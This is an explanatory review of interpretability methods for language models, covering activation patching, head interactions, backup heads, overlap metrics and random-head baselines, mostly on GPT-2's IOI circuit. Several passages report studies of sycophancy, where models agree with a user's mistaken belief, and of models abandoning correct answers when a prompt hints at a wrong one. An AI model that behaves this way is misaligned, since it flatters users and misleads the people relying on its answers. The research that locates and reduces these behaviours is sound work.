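These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the average. Head 10.6, for instance, has an average PIE of 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.65.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the ranking

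The agreement between noising and denoising varies with the task, the model and the corruption. On the IOI task, the rank correlation between the two is as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, the interactions between heads nearly disappear under symmetric token replacement, which swaps in tokens of the same kind, and the two rankings almost coincide.

The agreement between the rankings under symmetric replacement doesn't show that they capture the whole circuit, because both can miss the same part of it. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which ranked second when the corruption replaced every name. Nearly all of their measured effect came from interaction, so a corruption that suppresses the interaction also hides the heads.

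Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, since these help identify what each component tracks, and wide changes when checking a finished hypothesis. The IOI results fit this advice. They also mean that a ranking of heads is specific to one kind of corruption, so two papers that corrupt their prompts differently may well reach different conclusions about the same model even if neither has made a mistake.

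### Patching several heads together

Circuit claims concern sets of heads, and the effects of single heads need not add up to the effect of the set. For two heads,

*effect of corrupting both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + cross-interaction(A, B)*

The cross-interaction is the change in one head's NIE when the other is already corrupted. In the simple gates, it has the opposite sign to INT. In an OR gate, each head has an NIE of 0 but corrupting both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In an AND gate, each head has an NIE of 1 and corrupting both also has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is −1.

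A larger set has a cross-interaction for every pair, every trio and so on up to the whole set. For the 26 IOI heads that makes about 67 million terms. No one can measure them all, but one can treat the circuit as a single unit and the other 118 heads as another, which leaves one cross-interaction to find:

| Heads corrupted in the clean run | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
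| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it is not due to a few odd prompts. When the circuit works normally, the other 118 heads contribute 1.44 to the right answer. Once the circuit is corrupted, those heads push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too recovers about 1.08. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52.

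If the clean logit difference is about 3.56, as Wang and colleagues measured, corrupting all the heads lowers it by 3.68 to near zero, as expected when the heads no longer carry any information about Mary or John. Corrupting only the circuit lowers it by 4.75 to roughly −1.2, so the model now favours "John". Dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would give the circuit 129% of the heads' joint effect. The arithmetic is correct, but a circuit's "share" of a behaviour has no fixed meaning when the parts inside and outside it interact this strongly.

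All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative cross-interaction. One would expect this of links in a chain, since removing the receiver does less damage when the sender is already gone. The strongest negative cross-interaction is −0.503, between 8.6 and 5.5. Pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. Removing 8.6 halves the harm that 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62.

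The same method gave a new result on another task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Earlier work had described these MLPs as part of a chain. The difference suggests that each also partly compensates for the loss of the other.

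### Which backup heads are backups

If the eight backup name movers really do compensate for the loss of the name movers, corrupting one of them should do more harm once the name movers are out of action. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* contains the numbers for this test:

| Backup head | INT | NIE, name movers intact | NIE, name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
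| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |

Only the first four heads clearly do more when the name movers fail. Head 10.10 attends to and copies names much as a name mover does, but it contributes about the same whether or not they fail. Its INT is the most negative of the eight, which wrongly suggests that it is the likeliest backup. The interaction must be with some other part of the model. The INT of head 11.2 is also misleading, because it is practically zero even though the head switches from hurting the task to helping it when the name movers fail.

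The largest change is in the negative name mover 10.7, which is outside the backup group. Its NIE goes from −1.249 to +0.27, a change of about 1.5, while the changes in all eight backup heads sum to 1.06. So a good part of the recovery seems to come from this head no longer opposing the right answer.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained how this can happen. It found that head 10.7 lowers the score of a word when earlier components predict it and it has already appeared in the text. Removing the head that was copying "Mary" therefore leaves 10.7 with less to suppress. In a narrow task, this mechanism explained 39% of self-repair, which is when a model makes up for a damaged component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that the opposing heads are a regular part of the undamaged model. In its tests on the IOI task, all seven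 heads that followed the predicted pattern were opposing heads.

Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from other heads. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output often shrinks the stream, so the division scales up what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the 2% of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect. The final layer normalisation amplified the remaining signal in about 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with one from another prompt, and in every case when it was replaced with zeros.

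True backups do exist, and one can search for them directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a primary set of components, ranks the others by how much their ablation effect grows, and recovers the documented IOI backups. This seems to conflict with the four heads above that barely respond, though the two studies may not be measuring the same thing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets outputs to zero, which can disturb the model in ways that a corrupted prompt does not. I would therefore call a head a backup only relative to a specific primary set and the method used to remove that set.

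### Removing interactions or reporting them

One response is to look for a score that excludes the interaction. Denoising is the simplest candidate, but on the IOI task it misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. A milder corruption reduces the interaction but misses the induction heads.

*Slaying the Hydra* patches a set of heads while pinning some of the later heads to their pre-patch values, so that the later heads cannot compensate. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. In GPT-2, ordinary noising gave the three name movers a joint score of 0.14 and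 their backups 0.74. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which matches the intuition that the name movers are mainly responsible for the behaviour.

But pinning did not reliably find better circuits. The researchers built it into JuntaLearner, a search method that learns which sets of heads have large joint effects. Pinning every eligible head made the results worse on all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it made the chosen heads more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures. Considering sets of heads helped, since on all three models a search that began with large sets and gradually shrank them beat one that trained on single heads. Even so, the standard version of JuntaLearner scored nearly the same as ranking heads by ordinary noising (0.65 versus 0.64) on how much removing the chosen heads damaged task performance,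 averaged over 15 combinations of model and task.

The other response is to keep the interaction and report it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* defends this approach, arguing that no method is guaranteed to remove interactions without searching over combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models. The paper also argues that the interaction is informative. Its sign and size roughly separate the IOI heads by function, with most name movers and the heads that resemble them negative and the heads that detect repetition positive. A large INT is a sign that a head's effect depends on the prompt, or that ranking heads one by one will miss part of the mechanism. Epidemiologists already study mediated interactions in their own right for similar reasons.

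I find this case persuasive for reporting INT, since anyone who has run noising and denoising already has the four numbers it requires. The case is weaker for using INT to explain what a head does. The authors point out that the IOI circuit has unusually distinct groups of heads, which earlier knockouts of whole groups had already identified. In a model whose parts do not divide so neatly, an INT would mix many relationships together.

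A single score can also hide effects that cancel out, as it does for head 11.2. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, illustrate the general problem with a function of three bits that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. You need all three bits to predict the output better than chance. Some standard pairwise interaction scores are zero for this function, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, where it can look like overlap. The researchers propose reporting three numbers for each component: its smallest contribution in any context, how much of its solo contribution disappears when others are present, and how much it gains from them. Computing these exactly requires testing every combination of components, which they did for ten GPT-2 heads (1,024 combinations) but which is infeasible for all 144.

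### Activations the model would never produce

All of these scores rely on runs that mix activations from two prompts. Patching head 9.9's clean output into a corrupted run puts a signal for "Mary" into a computation about Alice and Bob. Each part comes from a real prompt, but perhaps no prompt would produce the combination. Critics worry that the result then describes how the model reacts to an artificial state rather than how it normally works.

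*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. It also reports measurements of three common types of intervention on real models, all of which moved activations away from their natural distribution.

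Leaving the distribution can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the direction of the change. It can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built, a positive score means "class A". When they added the average difference between the classes to an example of class B, the score rose from 0 to 0.5, but the whole increase came from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

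The best-known dispute concerns patches to part of a component's output. Researchers often look for a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of a component's activations, that carries a piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can succeed when it combines one direction that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant. In their toy network, an input *x* produces three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value normally carries the signal. Patching an equal mixture of the first two from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the third value.

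They found a similar case in the IOI task, at the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching the whole MLP from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order raised the logit difference by 8%. Patching only along a direction trained to change the answer reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so the problem does not affect every such patch.

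Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good explanations. When applied to the third hidden value of the toy network, which does carry the signal, it removes 80% of the effect, so the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the IOI evidence weak, because the 46.7% reduction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this point by noting that several components usually share a signal, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. I think Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument on the IOI case because, even if their test is flawed, a direction inside the MLP had a large effect that the MLP as a whole did not have.

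In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one part can exceed the total only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. In the layer 8 MLP, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 percentage points. The researchers also show that training a direction to maximise its effect finds such parts. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Changing only the training objective, to match the effect of a whole replacement, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. They recommend patching the whole state as a reference for any learned direction.

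Patching a complete head involves no learned direction, so the procedure doesn't search for an exaggerated effect. It still creates hybrid runs, though: noising puts a corrupted head in a clean model, and denoising puts a clean head in a corrupted model. If a head has a sizeable effect in both, as 8.10 does with a PIE of 0.254 and an NIE of 0.960, its score is less likely to result from one artificial combination than the score of 8.6, which has an effect in only one.

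## Comparing a selected set with a known circuit

Set overlap counts how many of the components a method selected also appear in a reference set, usually a published circuit. Unlike patching, it requires no runs of the model. The count is easy to misread because it depends on the sizes of both sets, how the heads are spread across layers, and even how the researcher ordered heads with equal scores.

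### Precision, recall and the Jaccard index

Suppose a method selects *k* components, the reference set contains *R*, and *h* components (the hits) are on both lists. Researchers commonly report one or more of three scores:

- *recall at k = h / R*, the share of the reference set that the method found
- *precision = h / k*, the share of the selection that belongs to the reference set
- *Jaccard index = h / (k + R − h)*, the number of shared components divided by the number on either list (some papers call this "intersection over union")

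If a selection of 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads includes five from a seven-head reference set, as in Chouman and colleagues' retrieval test, recall at 30 is 5/7 (0.71). Precision is 5/30 (0.17), and the Jaccard index is 5/32 (0.16).

The same result therefore scores well on recall and poorly on precision and the Jaccard index, mostly because the lists differ in length. Even if all seven reference heads were among the 30, precision and the Jaccard index would only reach 7/30, or 0.23. Recall never falls as the selection grows, and it reaches 1 when all 144 heads are selected, so a recall figure means little without *k*.

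### How many hits to expect by chance

Thirty heads are 20.8% of the model's heads, so a random selection of 30 will contain, on average, 20.8% of any reference set. In the example, chance recall is therefore 0.21, or about 1.5 of the seven reference heads. The selected set contains five of them, 3.4 times as many.

To find out how often luck alone would do this well, one can use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply it to the overlap between circuits. If the model has *N* heads, the probability of exactly *h* hits is

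*P(h) = C(R, h) · C(N − R, k − h) / C(N, k)*

where *C(n, r)* is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. With *N* = 144, *k* = 30 and *R* = 7, the probability is about 0.0042 for five hits, 0.0003 for six and 0.00001 for seven. The total, 0.0045, is the probability of five or more hits, so a random selection would do this well about once in 220 tries.

### Why the comparison should match layers

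The calculation assumes that a random selection is equally likely to include any head, but the heads in a circuit tend to cluster in certain layers. In the IOI circuit, 13 of the 26 heads are in the last three of the model's 12 layers, and six of those are in layer 10. If we draw 26 heads at random from the whole model, we should expect 4.7 of them to be in the circuit, compared with 9.4 if we draw only from the last three layers. Someone who knew only that the model copies names in its late layers could therefore double the expected overlap.

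A layer-matched null removes this advantage by keeping the number of selected heads in each layer and randomising which heads they are. Suppose (the layers are invented) that the seven reference heads all lie in layers 7 to 10, with two in each of three layers and one in the fourth, and that the method selected six of the 12 heads in each of these layers and six heads from other layers. A random selection with the same layer counts would include 3.5 reference heads on average. It would include five or more about 22% of the time, so the five hits that looked like a one-in-220 event are unremarkable under this null.

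The method may still have found the right layers by itself. The layer-matched test deliberately doesn't count this. It checks whether the method can distinguish between heads in the same layer, as a list of individual heads implies it can.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used both kinds of null in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In one set of prompts, a user proposed a right or wrong answer and asked for confirmation. The other set asked whether a statement was true. For each set, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output differed between the right and wrong versions. Pandey then compared the top √N heads from each ranking, rounded up, where N is the number of heads in the model, so that chance would give an overlap of about one head.

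In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists had 13 heads in common. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, and the hypergeometric test gave a probability below 0.001 for each. For the layer-matched test, Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer 10,000 times. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way, with a probability below 0.0001, so clustering by layer doesn't explain it.

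Even the stricter null does not rule out the possibility that the sets overlap because some heads are active in almost any task. When Pandey compared sycophancy with unrelated tasks, such as judging the sentiment or topic of a text, the overlap was still four to seven times chance. In Gemma-2-2B, a comparison task with no judgement of correctness shared five of the top 15 heads with sycophancy. By the hypergeometric formula, the probability of an overlap that large under random selection is about 0.002. A small probability therefore rules out random selection, but it does not establish that the shared heads have anything to do with the behaviour. The overlap with an unrelated task is a more demanding baseline, and an overlap of 13 of 15 heads exceeds that too.

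The ratio to chance is also a poor way to compare models. Llama-3.1-70B shared 57 of its top 72 heads, a smaller fraction than Gemma-2-2B shared, but its overlap was 56 times chance, while Gemma's was 12 times. The difference arises because Llama has 5,120 heads and Gemma has 208. For this reason, Pandey also reports the shared fraction.

### Agreement by layer is weaker evidence than agreement by head

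Some papers report that two methods selected the same layers, which is much easier to achieve than selecting the same heads. Thirty heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small come from an average of 11.4 of the 12 layers. Two such draws have a Jaccard index of about 0.12 by head and 0.90 by layer.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) give an experimental example of this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They had the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B solve 32 arithmetic word problems, with and without writing out its steps. They patched heads' activations from the run with steps into the run without, and selected the heads that moved the output furthest towards that of the run with steps. They measured this movement in two ways, which gave two selections per problem. As a control, they injected random vectors instead of real activations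 and selected heads using the same two measures.

| Selections compared | Jaccard index by head | Jaccard index by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The two from real activations | 56.4% | 69.9% |
| The two from random vectors | 7.5% | 42.4% |

Agreement between the random-vector control selections is almost six times as high when measured by layer instead of by head. Comparing heads distinguishes the real selections from the control far better than comparing layers does.

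The control favours heads that react strongly to any disturbance, so it is not a uniform random draw. Zeroing the heads in one of the random-vector selections reduced the model's accuracy from 65.6% to 12.5%, while zeroing heads drawn uniformly at random reduced it to 37.5%. Layer 14 was the most common layer in every selection, including those from random vectors, so its prominence may reflect sensitivity to disturbance more than any role in reasoning. Dura and colleagues also report a "minimum-overlap coverage", which divides the hits by the size of the smaller set. In the GPT-2 example this equals recall, because the reference set is the smaller one.

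### Overlap between the circuits for two tasks

Researchers also use overlap to test whether a model handles two tasks in the same way. Merullo and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit with its circuit for the Colored Objects task. In a typical prompt, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil. They ran path patching on each task and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The circuits shared 25 heads, while four were only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. The reported overlap of 78% (25 of 32) is therefore a Jaccard index. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

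To check whether any two tasks would overlap this much, the researchers added two more tasks. The circuit for choosing a later year had 18 components, three of which were in the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16, four of which were in both the IOI and the Colored Objects circuits. The paper reports these overlaps as 17% and 25%, but here the percentages are shares of the new circuit alone. As Jaccard indices with the IOI circuit, they would be about 7% and 10%, so the contrast with 78% is larger than it appears.

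Comparing the two lists of heads showed the researchers where to intervene. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly, and the heads missing from that circuit were three inhibition heads (the S-inhibition heads of the IOI task) and a negative mover head. Perhaps the model failed because these heads were not steering it away from the wrong colours. When the researchers forced the four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads, which copy the answer, also attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the IOI circuit predicts. This result is much better evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap.

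A head can be missing from the selected set and still be active on the task. The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but path patching gave them a low score because they spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike, so it didn't help. When the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task were compared, the two tasks had five heads in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet at least five of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did the same job on both tasks. Low overlap does not rule out a similar mechanism, since a large model can have several heads that do the same work.

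High overlap also doesn't guarantee that the shared heads do the same thing. Pandey found that heads involved in sycophancy about facts also ranked highly when the model agreed or disagreed with opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the residual-stream direction for agreement was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. The cosine between them was below 0.14 in absolute value, where a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction.

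### Similar overlap, different performance

Hanna and colleagues tested directly whether overlap predicts how well a circuit works. They built circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Their measure was faithfulness, which here means how much of the model's normal performance remains when everything outside the circuit carries corrupted signals. (They scaled each result by how well the task's own circuit did.)

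Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap predicted quite well whether circuits would work on each other's tasks. The correlation between the Jaccard index of the circuits' nodes and their cross-task faithfulness was 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from the easy cases, since circuits with little in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do. Every pair shared some nodes (a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25), but most pairs had a cross-task faithfulness near zero.

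Intermediate overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming the category a thing belongs to (as in "diamonds, and other gems") had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two tasks that involve choosing a larger number had a similar index, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

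The Jaccard index can't capture the difference between 0.61 and 0.2 because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit is much larger, so it probably contains more of what other tasks need. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, which does depend on direction. Recall reflected the category circuit's wide coverage, but it made some tasks, such as the category task and the number tasks, look more alike than they were.

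A match with the published circuit for the *same* task can be just as misleading. The researchers looked for the smallest edge attribution patching (EAP) circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manually discovered IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the later-year task reached 51%. Overlap counts every component equally, but a single missing connection can make a circuit fail. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP left out the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits failed until they contained about a thousand edges. At around 250 edges, EAP-IG's circuit worked well, yet EAP's overlapped more with the circuit from activation patching.

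### How ties can create overlap

A ranking rule can produce agreement unrelated to the model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model, they counted the connections in the extracted circuit that passed through each head and selected the ten heads with the highest counts.

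The average Jaccard index was 0.666, roughly the value for two lists of ten heads that share eight. But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties in numerical order for both models, so both lists filled up with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the index fell to 0.028, or an average of about half a shared head per pair of lists.

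A significance test had not revealed the problem. The researchers had compared 0.666 with random draws from the 31 heads that appeared on at least one of the lists, which gave an average of 0.199 and a probability below 0.001. The lists were more alike than random draws, but a null should go through every step of the real selection, and these draws did not go through the tie-breaking rule.

The chance value also depends on the pool of candidates. Drawing from all 1,024 heads gives a chance value of about 0.005, one fortieth of the value for the 31-head pool. If the original index had been 0.1, it would have been well above chance for the full pool but below chance for the 31-head pool.

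Rankings based on interventions suggest that the two models use different heads. When Sheng and Fu ranked heads by the effect of ablating or patching them, the average index over nine tasks was 0.00585, which is the value obtained if the two lists share one head in one task and none in the other eight. The connection counts still identified some causally important heads. Of their 90 selections for the ordinary model (ten heads for each of nine tasks), 31 were among the 100 heads with the largest ablation effects, compared with about nine expected by chance. So a method can pick out important heads better than chance within each model and still be wrong about what two models have in common.

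### Where the reference set comes from

All of these scores treat the reference set as correct. How far one can trust it depends on how someone made it.

Most reference sets, including the IOI circuit, come from researchers who searched a model by hand, so a comparison with such a set depends on their thresholds and on what they chose to examine. The list for the IOI circuit contains no MLPs, so a method that correctly selects an important MLP would score lower on precision. Hanna and colleagues dropped MLPs from their comparison with the IOI circuit for this reason, and they warn that manual circuits may be unreliable in general. Merullo and colleagues also say that the criteria for including a component are not well defined.

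The reference set can also favour methods that resemble the one used to find it. For the IOI circuit, the noising ranking has a recall at 26 of 0.73 and the denoising ranking 0.54. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by noising, so the reference set probably favours noising, and the higher recall does not show that noising is the better method.

One can also use the output of a slower, more exact method as the reference for a faster one. This measures how well the fast method approximates the slow one, but it doesn't show that either is right, because both may make the same error. For example, if activation patching misses components that back each other up, EAP can miss the same ones and still agree with the reference.

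Closer agreement with the reference ranking, from activation patching, doesn't always produce a better circuit. Across all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the reference than EAP-IG's was, but EAP-IG's circuits were generally at least as faithful and often more so. Most edges hardly matter, and how a method ranks them has little effect on the circuit. EAP-IG agreed better with the reference on roughly the first 50 edges, which matter most.

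**A compiled or planted circuit.** The third option is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. Tracr compiles a human-written program into transformer weights, so its user knows which components carry out each step. InterpBench is a collection of transformers, each trained to follow a specified circuit, with a penalty for any influence from components outside it. In these models, a selected component outside the known circuit is a false positive, whereas a head missing from a manual reference set might be part of the circuit that the manual analysis overlooked.

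These models may be too tidy. A compiled transformer has none of the redundancy that ordinary training produces, and a planted circuit is probably more clearly separated from the rest of its model than a circuit in GPT-2 is. A method could do well on both and still fail on a model with backup heads and heads that oppose the right answer. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that can't recover a circuit from a model built to contain it is unlikely to work on a messier one. Knowing the rules of the task is also not enough to identify the circuit. Sheng and Fu wrote the rules behind every proof in their data, but they couldn't tell from those rules which heads their models would use.

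### What a match is worth

High recall shows that a new method selects most of the components that earlier work identified. If the earlier researchers intervened on those components, some of their evidence applies to the heads on both lists, but only as far as they tested those heads separately. In the example, recall gives no information about what the other 25 heads do, and it doesn't establish what the five shared heads do on their own. If all seven reference heads form an AND gate, restoring only five of them in a corrupted run will have no effect. If the other 25 include heads that work against the right answer, restoring all 30 could make the output worse.

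In the sycophancy study, the overlap between sets of heads could not have predicted which interventions would work. Most heads were shared in both Gemma-2-2B (13 of 15) and Llama-3.1-70B (57 of 72). Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had a clear effect on sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads' outputs. Pandey thinks that other components in the larger model make up for the loss, and a different intervention on that model did have a clear effect. Pandey acknowledges that the overlap could be a coincidence between two rankings, and used path patching to check. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993.

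Overlap is still worth computing first, because it takes seconds and can reveal a mistake before researchers spend computing time on thousands of patches. If a new method finds almost none of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the most likely explanation is a mistake, such as numbering the layers from one when the published list starts from zero. Readers can judge the result if the paper gives the raw counts, the size of both lists, the rule for ties and a layer-matched probability. If the recall is well above the layer-matched baseline, the next step is to patch the selected heads and compare the effect with that of patching random heads from the same layers.

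## Comparing selected heads with random heads: a GPT-2 case where overlap and causation part

Patching any 30 heads in GPT-2 small will change the logit difference by some amount. To learn whether the choice of heads mattered, one has to patch other sets of 30 and compare. A selected set shows causal enrichment if patching it has a larger effect than patching matched random sets. As a ratio,

*causal enrichment = effect of the selected set / average effect of matched random sets*

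A ratio of 1 means that the selection did no better than chance. A higher ratio can still be luck, so the ratio needs a significance test. The simplest one patches many random sets and counts how many do at least as well as the selected one:

*p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)*

If 20 of 999 random sets match or beat the selected set, p is 21/1,000, or 0.021. A ratio of 1.75 may not be significant if random sets vary a lot, while a ratio of 1.1 may be significant if they hardly vary. The ratio is useless when random sets have almost no effect, because its denominator is close to zero.

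Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that selected heads had a much larger effect than random ones. They studied language models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". They replaced each head's output with its output from the prompt without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected. Then they patched the top eight heads together, almost entirely on examples they had not used for the ranking. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this corrected 69% to 92% of the answers, while patching random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%.

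### What a random set should match

Every such comparison matches the number of heads. Also matching their layers makes the test harder, because heads in some layers have larger effects whatever their function. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), which patches several of the heads that Gupta and colleagues identified, uses three random sets of heads from the circuit's layers as its baseline. Gupta and colleagues' work in Gemma-2-2b shows why matching layers can matter. They tested whether heads that read the hint act on the answer through certain later heads. Three random heads from the circuit's layers also acted through those later heads, so the route was not specific to the heads that read the hint.

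Another choice is whether the random sets may contain heads from the circuit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) draws its random heads only from outside the set of heads that had significant effects, which makes the baseline easier to beat than drawing from the whole model would. Thirty heads drawn from all 144 in GPT-2 small include, on average, 5.4 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and those heads raise the baseline. Drawing from the whole model is the fairer test of a method for finding important heads, since random guessing would also find some.

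A comparison with only a few random sets can also mislead if some of them happen to contain an important component. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues exchanged the attention patterns of six middle layers between two training stages of the same model. This moved 61% to 73% of the difference in how strongly hints swayed the two versions. In one model family, exchanging some random sets of layers moved just as much, 63% to 74%. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains one of the circuit's main heads. The researchers then drew 20 new sets without that layer, and none moved as much as 30%. They set the rule for the new controls before running them, but after seeing the first results.

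### Retrieving heads by description

Chouman and colleagues built their retrieval system to answer questions such as "which heads copy earlier tokens?", not to discover circuits. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, their software fills in six fields:

| Field | What it records about a head |
|---|---|
| Entity | Layer and head number |
| Semantics | How much it attends to four targets: the token that would continue a repeated sequence, the indirect object in IOI prompts, the previous token and the current token |
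| Relations | How its activity correlates with that of other heads, and what happens when both are ablated |
| Descriptor | Induction and copying scores, and how much the model's predictions suffer without the head |
| Guidance | How to intervene on it |
| Attention | Induction and copying scores, the size of its weight matrices and its attention by position |

Templates turn the fields into short texts. A separate model converts each text and the user's query into vectors. The system then ranks the heads by how close their vectors are to the query's. It worked best with only the Semantics and Relations fields. With all six fields, recall at 30 was 0.196, about what a random draw of 30 heads would give.

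The first version of the Semantics field used 48 linguistic categories, such as nouns and punctuation, instead of those four targets. It correctly identified only three of 16 heads whose roles earlier papers had described, while the version in the table identified 13. One of the four targets is the indirect object, and a head counts as a name mover largely because it attends to the indirect object, so some overlap with the published circuit is built into the descriptions.

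Finding five of the seven reference heads would give a recall of 0.714, but the paper reports 0.411, averaged over eight wordings of the query. That is 23 hits out of a possible 56, or 2.9 heads per wording. The five are presumably the result for the best wording. The difference matters because a random draw would include three or more reference heads about once in six tries, but five or more only about once in 220.

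The average recall over eight wordings, 0.411, is still better evidence than any single list with three hits. Chouman and colleagues also tested versions of the system in which they had divided the same text among the fields at random. Those versions had a recall of 0.20 to 0.22, close to the chance level of 0.21 and significantly below 0.411 (p < 0.01). So the retrieved heads match the reference list about twice as well as chance.

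### Patching the retrieved heads

Next, the researchers patched the retrieved heads on 80 pairs of IOI prompts and measured the fraction of the logit difference restored. They did the same for the seven reference heads and for random sets of each size, averaging the random results over three seeds. The ratios and the shares per head in this table follow from their figures:

| Heads patched | Fraction restored | Random heads, same number | Ratio | Share per selected head | Share per random head |
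|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 reference | 0.117 | about 0.05 | 2.3 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 7 retrieved | 0.037 | about 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 15 retrieved | 0.088 | about 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 20 retrieved | 0.182 | about 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 30 retrieved | 0.409 | 0.233 | 1.8 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

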